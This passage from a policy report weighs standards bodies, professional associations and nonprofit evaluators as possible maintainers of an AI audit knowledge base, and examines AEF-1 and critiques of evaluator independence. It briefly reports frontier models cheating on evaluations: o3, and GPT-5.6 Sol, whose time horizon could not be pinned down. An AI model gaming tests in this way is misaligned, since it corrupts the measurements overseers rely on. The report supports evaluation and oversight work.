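| Longest interval between ISO reviews | 5 years | 37 |
| European standard, current average | about 6 years | 45 |

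The comparison overstates the problem in one way, because a new leading model doesn't necessarily make the old methods fail. Advice to keep full logs of a test has survived many releases. The more relevant measure is how often a release exposes a fault in the guidance, and nobody appears to have measured that. Cheating in tests is one example. METR described it in OpenAI's o3 in mid-2025, and a year later cheating made it impossible to pin down the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A standard begun at the time of the o3 report would have appeared around the end of 2026 at the earliest.

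Some standards bodies keep living documents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, marks some texts as "Living Recommendations" and publishes snapshots of them, including a specification that helps people with disabilities use web pages. W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications Working Group Charter* (2025) dates the first public draft of the specification's next version to January 2024 and lists the third quarter of 2026 as its expected completion. So even a living standard can take about two and a half years to agree on, though readers can follow the public draft in the meantime.

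### What fifty experts said

Roberts and Ziosi based their study on 50 semi-structured interviews centred on one case, standards for reducing harmful bias in large language models. They sought people who write standards at the traditional bodies, people at competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people in government and companies who use the standards. They wanted this mix because those who write standards have an interest in their own institution doing the work.

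Interviewees thought that international standards could help, but doubted that the process of writing them could keep up. A standard needs consensus, and researchers have not agreed on what fairness means for a system that writes text instead of sorting people into groups. Attempts to include more people had sometimes slowed the work further, because newcomers who could not regularly attend reopened questions the committee had nearly settled.

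Interviewees also doubted that technical committees could settle disputes about values. One pointed to the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate for a protected group below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. The interviewee thought a standard built on this rule would be illegal to apply in the UK. An ISO/IEC report on bias avoids the difficulty by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

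Adoption was another concern. Companies already face overlapping documents from standards bodies, consortia and government institutes, and interviewees described a general sense of being overwhelmed. A shared knowledge base could reduce the confusion if auditors accepted it as the main reference, but otherwise it would add to the confusion.

Roberts and Ziosi consider whether newer organisations should replace the traditional standards bodies altogether, as happened with the internet, where the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards prevailed over ISO's. They reject the comparison because internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work together, whereas an AI model works without a common audit method. Developers therefore have less reason to agree on a demanding method unless a government or customer pushes them.

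Roberts and Ziosi also reject simply speeding up ISO, because faster procedures could weaken the consensus that gives its standards their authority, and ISO would still be slower than consortia or government institutes. Instead, they recommend that standards bodies handle well-established, "trailing-edge" matters such as management processes and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to more agile partners. A standard might cover when to test a model and what to document, while a partner's specification would contain the test. The consortium MLCommons already has a formal liaison with ISO/IEC's AI committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found that links with government AI institutes appeared weak.

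The interviews are evidence of how people close to the process see it, not of how well its standards work. Fairness is also an unusually political subject, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their case represents all of AI. Their conclusion about speed is the best supported, since the European delays are further evidence for it. The doubts about values apply only partly to AI audits. Countries' laws don't conflict over how to score a model that cheats, but a committee would still have to decide whether an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high.

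### NIST's zero drafts

NIST has tried to shorten the process by doing much of the early writing itself. In its zero drafts project, announced in March 2025, it collects comments from anyone interested and writes a preliminary standard that is as complete as possible. It then gives the draft to INCITS/AI, which may propose it to SC 42. This lets people who cannot spend years on a committee contribute, and it gives the committee a draft to work from.

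NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a proposed standard for AI testing that would define terms such as testing, evaluation, verification and validation, explain how they relate, and help organisations choose methods that suit their aims. Common definitions would help auditors, since METR, NIST and AISI define cheating differently. But NIST left specific methods for an appendix and wrote that the field was "developing too rapidly" for a detailed technical standard.

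A zero draft can save time before the formal process begins, but SC 42 must still agree on the text and put it to a vote. NIST does not expect to maintain the document after handing it over and will have no more say than an ordinary contributor. Evaluators who found a fault after publication would have to ask the committee for a revision.

### The Appia Foundation

A newer project, the Appia Foundation, would write the detailed layer outside ISO. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced it on 17 June 2026. Appia will turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check, with one layer of specifications for what is required and another for how to evaluate it. OpenAI, a founding member, said that working in the open could bring greater speed, transparency and accountability. Members were still drafting the specifications after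 the launch, so there is no record yet of how fast they can revise them.

Appia also plans for companies to reuse evidence. If a model provider has shown that its model meets certain criteria, a company building a product on that model can rely on the result instead of repeating the assessment. This would save a great deal of work, but a mistake in the model's assessment would carry over to every product that relied on it. Appia would therefore need a way to trace and warn all the companies affected.

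The Appia Foundation says its members write the specifications in working groups that any member can join. Of the thirteen founders, four provide models, platforms or computing (Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), six use AI in fields such as industry and payments, two assess AI systems, and one insures them. None is a university, government or civil society group, though Appia plans an advisory board to involve all three. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* objects that the founders are writing rules they will have to follow. An advisory board would answer that objection only if it could block or change a specification.

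Some Appia specifications may later become formal standards. ISO and IEC's Publicly Available Specification procedure lets an outside organisation submit a finished text for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this procedure involves less rigorous scrutiny and so creates a risk of corporate capture. A specification that developers helped write could gain the authority of an international standard without the long debate that an ordinary standard goes through.

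### Who sits on the committees

Roberts and Ziosi report that corporate participants still outweigh those from civil society and universities on the traditional committees too. One interviewee said large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some interviewees said multinational companies place experts on several national committees, which lets one company influence several votes that ISO counts as independent.

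Defenders reply that membership is open. A university or campaign group can usually apply to join its national committee, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards-making process they had taken part in. But joining takes money and time. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months, the length of ISO's shortest projects, to become comfortable with the process. Members from poorer countries often abstain because they cannot follow the work closely enough. NIST and the UK's AI Standards Hub have invited outsiders to comment on drafts, but some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that anything short of full participation would give them little influence.

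Outsiders cannot easily check how large the imbalance is, because many standards bodies publish little about who proposed or drafted a text. This has become an issue for the AI Act. In May, The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported that an inquiry was open. After the inquiry, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission in November. A maintainer could go further by publishing every committee member's employer and funding alongside each decision.

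A committee without frontier developers would miss evidence about faulty tests, because those developers often see the faults first. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and some other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from formal standards work. OpenAI has since said in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it takes part in SC 42. Its engineers could bring such evidence to the committee, but they should not also vote on how auditors test OpenAI's models.

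### Standards that readers must buy

ISO and its national members sell most of their standards. A researcher who suspects a fault in a method may have to pay to read it, and copyright stops evaluators from posting a corrected copy. Others also could not continue the record if its maintainer failed. Appia promises free specifications, but some will refer to standards that users may have to buy to apply the specifications in full.

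Standards bodies can make their texts free to read. When W3C planned to submit its e-book specifications to ISO and IEC, it expected them to remain free on its own site and be free on ISO's, according to W3C's *Publishing Maintenance Working Group Charter* (2025). The Commission's reform would set rules on access to standards that support EU law, following rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. But a standards body that gave its AI texts away would lose part of the income that makes it independent of donors.

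### A smaller role

A standards body is best suited to maintaining the parts of the knowledge base that change slowly: definitions, record-keeping, report templates, and rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. It is poorly suited to keeping a restricted annex, because its drafts circulate among dozens of national members. ISO and IEC also have no laboratory of their own to check reported faults in frontier models, so they would depend on evidence from members or partners.

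For GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing standard could have required auditors to report all three time horizons and disclose any right the developer had to block their conclusions. A partner that could issue a new version within weeks would have had to choose the scoring rule.

ISO's drafting rules offer a way to connect the two by letting a standard cite another document without a date, so that the latest edition applies. The partner could then change the scoring rule without a new ISO vote. Committee members may resist this because they would be lending their authority to text they had not approved. NIST's outline, for example, limits its formal references to existing ISO documents.

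## Professional associations as maintainers

AI auditors could maintain the knowledge base themselves through a professional association. Such a body admits people who do similar work, trains and examines them, and may expel those who break its rules. Accountants and engineers have had such associations for more than a century. AI auditors can choose between a few young groups and some large associations in related fields.

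### What practitioners know

An auditor who uses a method on many clients finds out where it fails. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest online platforms to hire independent auditors, whose work includes checking recommendation algorithms. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes the early audits, which followed European Commission rules based on ISAE 3000, a standard that accountants use for assurance on anything other than past financial results. Audit firms could check whether a platform had a process for managing risk and followed its own policies. They struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because hardly any criteria existed, so each firm developed its own. An association could have collected these private criteria, compared how well they worked and published the best.

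Recognition by an association might also make a method easier to use. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Auditors may presume that criteria from a recognised body are suitable, but must justify criteria developed for a single job, which Brown says most AI audits still rely on. He argues that accountants settled the general rules on independence and reporting long ago, and that AI auditors should work on open technical questions, such as how many outputs to sample from a system that answers differently each time. Brown runs an audit firm, BABL AI, so he gains if AI auditing becomes an established profession. But his account of the platform audits is more credible because it shows that his own trade was unprepared.

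A professional association can fund a knowledge base from dues and exam fees, which come in every year whether or not developers like the latest revision. The training company Global Knowledge's *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)* page lists one AI audit exam at €520 before tax, so a thousand candidates would pay about half a million euros. An association for AI auditors alone would have fewer people to collect from. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in the UK, a field that includes auditing. If a fifth of them paid £200 a year, that would raise £500,000, enough to employ perhaps five specialists.

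An association can also require a method as a condition of membership, which a standards body cannot do. Australia's branch of the Institute of Internal Auditors, for example, investigates alleged breaches of its code under a *Member Conduct Complaint Process*. But expulsion matters only if clients or the law require membership. Few if any clients or laws require it of AI auditors, so an expelled auditor could keep working.

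### Four associations

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) is the only one of the four founded specifically for this work. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported at the IAAA's launch that the association planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certificate. An IAAA working group has since produced an Audit Body of Knowledge, according to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025). A-LIGN is a compliance audit firm, and one of its executives leads the working group.

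The IAAA also helped organise a closed meeting of about 40 people in Seville in June 2025. Participants declared that the field still lacked agreed methods, benchmarks and audit procedures, and promised to develop "minimum viable audit" frameworks for different uses. In May 2026, Brown, an IAAA co-founder, wrote that the association was still developing its code of conduct and a way to recognise training. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) credits the IAAA with an auditor certificate, but BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) presents that programme as the firm's own.

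The IAAA doesn't appear to have published a timetable for revising its body of knowledge or a rule for approving changes. At its launch, its founders discussed algorithms that approve healthcare claims and price car insurance. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's announcement of the Seville meeting, *Stanford Conference on AI Auditing* (2025), lists the model developer Cohere among the guests, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

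ISACA, an association for IT auditors with well over 100,000 members, is much larger. In May 2025 it launched a credential called Advanced in AI Audit, for people who already hold an audit or accounting qualification. It also publishes a review manual, courses and an AI audit toolkit. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* describes 90 questions in three areas. A third of the exam covers governance and risk, including how to advise an organisation that is adopting AI. This part of the syllabus is written for a company that uses a model, not for someone testing what an unreleased model can do, although ISACA claims that certified members can audit large language models.

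The new credential has little revision history. Committees of ISACA members help study what practitioners do at work, and ISACA bases its exams on these studies. It revised the exam for its main IT audit qualification in 2019 and 2024. A five-year interval for the new credential would match the longest gap between ISO reviews.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) represents auditors who mostly work for the organisations they examine. A dedicated board approves its general standards after public consultation, and the last two versions date from 2017 and 2024. National branches have applied the standards to AI. IIA Kazakhstan's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* interprets the standard on competence as now requiring knowledge of AI, and IIA Spain's *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes* includes a work programme for checking data quality, performance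 and bias. Both documents are for companies that use AI.

Frontier AI developers could also use internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the internal audit profession's standards to design a unit inside a developer that would check its control of catastrophic risks. The unit's staff could see more than most outsiders, but they would work for the developer, so their checks would not count as third-party audits, and they would need its permission to report faults to a shared knowledge base.

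ForHumanity is a charity rather than an ordinary membership association, but it trains and certifies auditors. It says it draws on more than 3,200 contributors to write audit criteria. Its record is the closest of the four to a living knowledge base. Its *IAAIS Audit Manual v1.5* (2023) has sections on requests for changes to an audit, "knowledge stores" and accrediting auditors. Certified auditors must accept ForHumanity's *Code of Ethics*, which an ethics committee keeps up to date. It's less clear who gives final approval to a change in the audit criteria.

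Much of ForHumanity's material concerns how an organisation governs its AI. Its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0*, for example, covers general-purpose AI but is written for organisations that buy such systems. The charity promises to recheck periodically which uses of AI the law prohibits in each of twelve jurisdictions. Anyone may copy the guidance for non-commercial purposes but, as with ISO's standards, others need permission to publish a corrected version.

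### The UK's attempt to build a profession

The UK government has decided that AI assurance needs a profession. In its September 2025 roadmap, it considered certifying people, certifying assurance processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms, and it chose to start with people. It warned that certifying a process could suggest agreement on methods where none exists and make it harder for firms to change their methods as practice improved. A knowledge base could create the same problems, so its maintainer would have to mark some entries as provisional.

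The main result so far is the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, leads it. Other members include BSI, NPL (the national measurement laboratory), UKAS (the accreditation service) and the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research group). BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, an account of the information assurers need, and recommendations on data standards and the profession's growth. A professional register is a likely way to show who follows the code.

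The consortium's tasks do not include writing test methods, and *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) assigns measurement to NPL and AISI. techUK, the trade body that runs the consortium's industry advisory group, expects AI auditors to be the first to get a professional certificate, but says no professional body yet sets and upholds standards for the field. In September 2026 the deputy president of BCS still described assurance as an "emerging profession" with unsettled career routes (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

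Even if the consortium meets its deadlines, it will have said more about who should count as an auditor than about how to audit. A later professional body could also work on audit methods, but it would have to agree with NPL and AISI on who does what.

### How American accountants gave up their rulebook

A professional association that maintained the AI audit knowledge base would have the kind of control that American accountants once had over accounting rules. In 1959 their national association, now called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), created the Accounting Principles Board to decide how companies should present their accounts. The board had about 20 unpaid, part-time members, most of them partners in accounting firms whose clients had to follow the board's decisions.

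A new tax credit for buying equipment showed how weak this arrangement was. Companies wanted to add the whole saving to their profits in the first year. In December 1962 the board told them to spread it over the life of the equipment. Some of the largest accounting firms refused to hold their clients to the rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies' reports, said it would accept either method. In 1964 the board allowed both methods. When it tried to reinstate the rule in 1971, Congress passed a law that let companies choose.

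Mergers caused another dispute. Under a method called pooling, two merging companies added their book values together and did not record what the buyer had paid, which often made later profits look higher. In 1970 the board set out to restrict pooling severely, but adopted weaker limits after companies and accounting firms objected. Critics also complained that the board worked slowly and took up problems one at a time, without an agreed theory of what accounts were for.

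In 1971 the AICPA asked a committee under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to review the system. The committee's 1972 report, *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards*, rejected a government takeover and proposed a board of seven full-time, paid members who would leave their firms and employers. A separate foundation would appoint the members and raise the money, and an advisory council would bring in outside views. The AICPA accepted the plan, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board took over in July 1973.

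The new design changed who controlled the decisions but kept practitioners' knowledge. Under Wheat's plan, four of the seven members were to come from public accounting practice. They no longer had clients to lose, and they had a permanent research staff and time to do the work. The foundation still relied on contributions from accounting firms and companies, so the reform did much more to make the members independent than to make their funding independent.

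The comparison with AI auditing is not exact, because the old board wrote rules for companies' accounts, whereas the knowledge base would mostly cover how auditors do their work. Accountants kept control of auditing methods for much longer. The AICPA wrote the auditing standards for listed companies until 2002, when Congress created a public regulator, the PCAOB, after a series of accounting scandals. The AICPA still writes the standards for audits of most private companies. An association can therefore maintain technical guidance for decades. But the tax credit dispute is a warning about decisions that clients care about, such as the choice of a scoring rule that makes a model look safe or dangerous.

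### Access, exams and clients

An association cannot make a frontier developer show it a model. The UK government reports that even ordinary assurance firms struggle to get information, because clients worry about trade secrets and security or don't know what an assurer needs. The UK consortium's work on information needs might help, since the government intends to turn it into guidelines for firms that commission assurance. Members who do get access to a developer usually owe it confidentiality, so they may be unable to tell the association about the most useful faults they find. An association could accept anonymous fault reports, but there are so few frontier developers that a detailed description of a new exploit might reveal whose model it came from.

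An exam syllabus has to stay fixed long enough for candidates to study it, but a faulty test method should change as soon as someone confirms the fault. ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* concedes that technology often changes faster than training, and offers the new credential as a remedy. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, a practitioner said that no university course existed and that learning was "all self-driven".

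Associations can reply that small revisions need not take years. The privacy association IAPP approved a minor update to its syllabus for AI governance professionals on 21 January 2025 and put it into effect on 3 February, according to its *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025). An AI auditors' association could go further by updating its methods continuously and basing each exam on a dated copy of them. That would solve the timing problem, but the association would still need staff who could check the methods.

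The members' financial ties to their clients are harder to deal with. The IAAA's founders wanted auditors to answer only to the public or a regulator and to have no financial ties to the companies they audit. Yet some of those founders run firms that clients pay for audits. Faveri and colleagues warned in 2024 that associations compete to sell credentials, which could lead to a race to offer easier and cheaper ones. This was a prediction, and they had no data on quality. ISACA has since entered the market, and the UK government says customers find it difficult to judge the certificates on offer. Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials.

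Brown answers that accountants have worked with paying clients for decades under rules on independence, ethics and the management of audit firms. Those rules help when an individual auditor misbehaves, but they do less to stop a committee of honest auditors from preferring methods that their clients will accept. The Accounting Principles Board, for example, could retreat over the tax credit without any member breaking an ethics rule.

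After METR got three conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an association could have asked its members whether they had seen similar cheating in other models, and required them to report all three figures in future audits. But it would have had no right to OpenAI's logs, and auditors who hoped to work for OpenAI could have voted on the scoring rule.

After the AICPA gave up setting accounting standards, its 1973 ethics code barred members from certifying that accounts followed accepted principles if the accounts materially departed from the new board's standards, except in unusual circumstances. An association of AI auditors could similarly enforce the use of a knowledge base that someone else maintained, by training members in each new version and disciplining those who ignored it.

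## Nonprofit evaluators as maintainers

A professional association can train auditors to use a test, but someone else has usually invented it. A few nonprofit research groups have invented many of the tests for frontier models. They include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which builds public tools for studying AI systems. One of them could maintain the knowledge base, or they could share the job through the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that released its own standard, AEF-1, in 2025.

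### Close to the faults

A nonprofit maintainer such as METR would begin with parts of the record that its own staff had written. METR invented the time horizon metric and reported cheating by an OpenAI model a year before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, notes that the UK and US government institutes used METR's tasks to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff also contributed to STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about their own evaluations, which then focused on chemical and biological weapons.

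These groups can also publish quickly. METR spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and it published its findings one week later, on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The shortest ISO process takes 18 months. The comparison favors METR because nobody has to vote on a research report. But a maintainer often needs to warn auditors about a faulty test before anyone has agreed on a replacement, and METR could do that within days.

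In the same review, METR weighed the evidence and contradicted the company that had given it access. Anthropic staff had estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person doesn't translate into an equal speedup for the company. It estimated that the company as a whole was moving at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

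SecureBio has worked out how to keep a test useful after developers have seen parts of it. It holds back a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody and regularly runs models on both sets. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the private ones, the shared tasks have probably leaked or the developer has tuned the model to them. SecureBio also puts canary strings in its files, unique pieces of text that make a leaked copy easy to find. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't work out which tasks to train for. A maintainer would need all these practices to run a restricted annex, although a nonprofit can't grant security clearances or impose criminal penalties for leaks.

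Test methods will probably need more revision as AI systems become more complex. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system or a group of agents. People who run the tests every month are likely to notice this before a committee does.

### METR, AVERI and the Forum

METR has the most technical experience of the three organisations. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it advises the European AI Office. But METR is also an evaluator with its own methods to defend, and if it maintained the knowledge base, it would be writing rules for its own assessments.

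The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has less of this problem. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes a think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier developers effective and universal. It plans pilot audits to show that the idea works, but does not aim to become a large auditor. Its staff write about standards and build tools such as BenchRisk, which rates the quality of benchmarks. Brundage suggests that auditors could apply BenchRisk to a developer's private tests and vouch for their quality without revealing them. A maintainer could use similar ratings to decide which tests to check first.

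AVERI has no formal authority. Brundage, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded the institute, says it will use "soft pressure" to improve audits, and he proposes a separate oversight body with the power to impose fines. He also wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would specify, for example, when a company must show auditors its training process and whether auditors should work on company laptops. If AVERI wrote this standard, it would be doing much of the maintainer's job.

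The AI Evaluator Forum brings both groups together. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members: Transluce, METR, AVERI, SecureBio, RAND, a Princeton project that compares AI agents, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. By November 2026 the Forum had twelve members. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, heads governance at Transluce and was previously acting director of the US government's AI institute, according to Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*. The Forum could maintain the knowledge base without depending on one group's methods if its members were willing to overrule each other.

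### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for a third-party evaluation. An evaluator applies it to one evaluation at a time, so meeting the standard doesn't certify an organisation as independent in general. It also doesn't cover how to score a test. In a knowledge base, it would supply most of the independence rules and some of the reporting templates, but the test procedures would have to come from elsewhere.

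*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's conditions on access, resources and autonomy. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it meets these conditions.

| Area | What AEF-1 requires | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | At least open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings, with enough computing and time | Requests a version without safety filters, and says in its report if access was too limited |
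| Control and conflicts | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, which discloses potential conflicts | Discloses any funding, and refuses payment that depends on results |
| Editorial freedom | The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results | Writes its own public report, after letting the developer mark confidential business information |
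| Transparency | Readers can see how the evaluator reached its results | Lists the tests, tools, settings, model versions and dates of access |

The standard also includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for each evaluation. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The checklist makes reports easier to compare because evaluators all answer the same questions. But they are reporting on themselves, and an accurate answer to a narrow question can leave out something important.

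*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites AEF-1 as version 1, updated on 4 December 2025, and lists seven authors for it, including people from Transluce, METR, AVERI and SecureBio. The citation dates from November 2026, so the Forum seems to have gone about a year without replacing the first version. That may be reasonable, because independence rules change more slowly than test methods. A living knowledge base would need a published rule on who can propose a change, who decides and how soon they must answer. SecureBio already promises some of this for its own practices, with a dated log of changes and corrections to reports that contain errors.

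So far, mostly members of the AI Evaluator Forum have adopted the standard. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on outside evaluators who work inside developers, lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions. This gives the standard some official weight, although the Office isn't a complete outsider, since it pays METR for technical advice. The Office has also worked on the same questions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on its workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

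The definition of "independent" now has practical consequences for developers. NPR reports that in September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". If nobody defines the term, each company can choose its own meaning. AEF-1 offers a ready definition, so its gaps could spread well beyond the Forum.

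METR had limited editorial freedom in its review of Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

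SecureBio's rules might not have prevented this. Developers may not redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, but they may mark confidential business information. Anthropic left the unfavourable conclusion in place but removed much of the support for it. An evaluator can publish such a report and rely on its own reputation. A maintainer would have a harder time telling auditors to change a method without showing them why, because the auditors would need to judge whether the evidence applied to their own work.

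### Bak-Coleman's criticism

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed case against the Forum's claim to independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced connections between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve members. He found that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to its standard, AEF-1, and in December he published a second post about it.

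Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that the standard has about 19 pages and 39 references but doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. Medical journals use a policy of about one page. The missing literature matters more than the length, because other fields have already dealt with most of the gaps he found.

Bak-Coleman's clearest example is the checklist question about staff who work for the developer. It covers only people who hold both jobs at once, so it misses anyone who recently left the developer, finished a consulting contract with it or has a job offer from it. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman says that one person on METR's review of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR answered "No" to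 the question, which was correct as the question was worded. He cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for the job talks, so METR appears to have told its readers about them anyway.

Two of his other cases concern past work. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman says the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the researcher's earlier job. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, but that leaves people to decide what is relevant, and people filling in a form tend to answer the questions on it. The Forum could easily add a look-back period that required evaluators to disclose former jobs. Evaluators wouldn't have to turn away everyone who had worked at a developer, so the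 Forum would keep their expertise.

AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in the company in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still held its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

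The Forum's September letter goes further than its standard, AEF-1, by saying that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators. This condition would apply to the host company's competitors as well as the host. A minority investment without voting power would still be allowed. The Forum could add the condition to AEF-1, and evaluators would then have to report whether they met it.

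Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about relatives and friends. He imagines an evaluator who leaves a developer, gives his shares to his sister and is then offered a job by her during the evaluation. He says no specific question in the checklist would reveal this. The example is contrived, but many people in AI safety know each other well, and a question about close relatives would add only one line to the checklist.

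Donors' investments are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with a large stake in a developer could lose money if an evaluator found the developer's model dangerous. An evaluator can ask a large donor about such investments, but it may not know who contributed to a pooled charitable fund. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the funding structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public would not trust an oil or tobacco monitor with similar funding.

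The pressure to preserve future access is the most serious of his objections, and a better disclosure form won't remove it. A developer can influence an evaluator it neither owns nor pays by declining to invite it back. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker to describe the same pressure on researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure. These researchers may avoid findings that put their access at risk, even if nobody asks them to. In its letter, the Forum calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unwelcome finding, but it can't require a developer to grant access.

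METR's record suggests that evaluators can sometimes resist this pressure. It published unflattering findings about GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's risk report. METR has also worked with at least five developers, so it risks less by offending one of them. But outsiders see only the reports METR publishes, so they can't tell whether it left out a question or phrased a result more gently to keep a relationship.

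Bak-Coleman's employment and investment examples show ties that readers should know about, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding because of those ties. They therefore don't establish his claim that the Forum's evaluations are "clearly captured". The examples do show that AEF-1 needs revision, and its supporters never claimed otherwise. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard", and the Forum's letter says that "far more work" is necessary. A revision could use journals' rules as a model for the questions on past employment, relatives and competitors.

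### Who pays the evaluators

METR received funding commitments of roughly $71 million over six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures are not quite comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. The commitments are still about seven times CAISI's yearly allocation and close to the UK institute's annual budget. At $250,000 a year per employee, they would fund about 280 person-years of work, and a knowledge base would need only a small part of that.

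The growth shows how quickly donors can respond when they become worried about AI. They could also move on to another cause, and METR has no membership fees or exam income to fall back on. A donor who disliked a revision could leave without explaining why. Having many different donors reduces the risk, and METR's include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

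METR does not accept money from AI companies or payment for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it use their models for free. This saves METR money, but a developer could make its research more expensive by withdrawing the tokens. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as a resource that the evaluator controls for the funded period, but they treat a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control because the provider can withdraw them.

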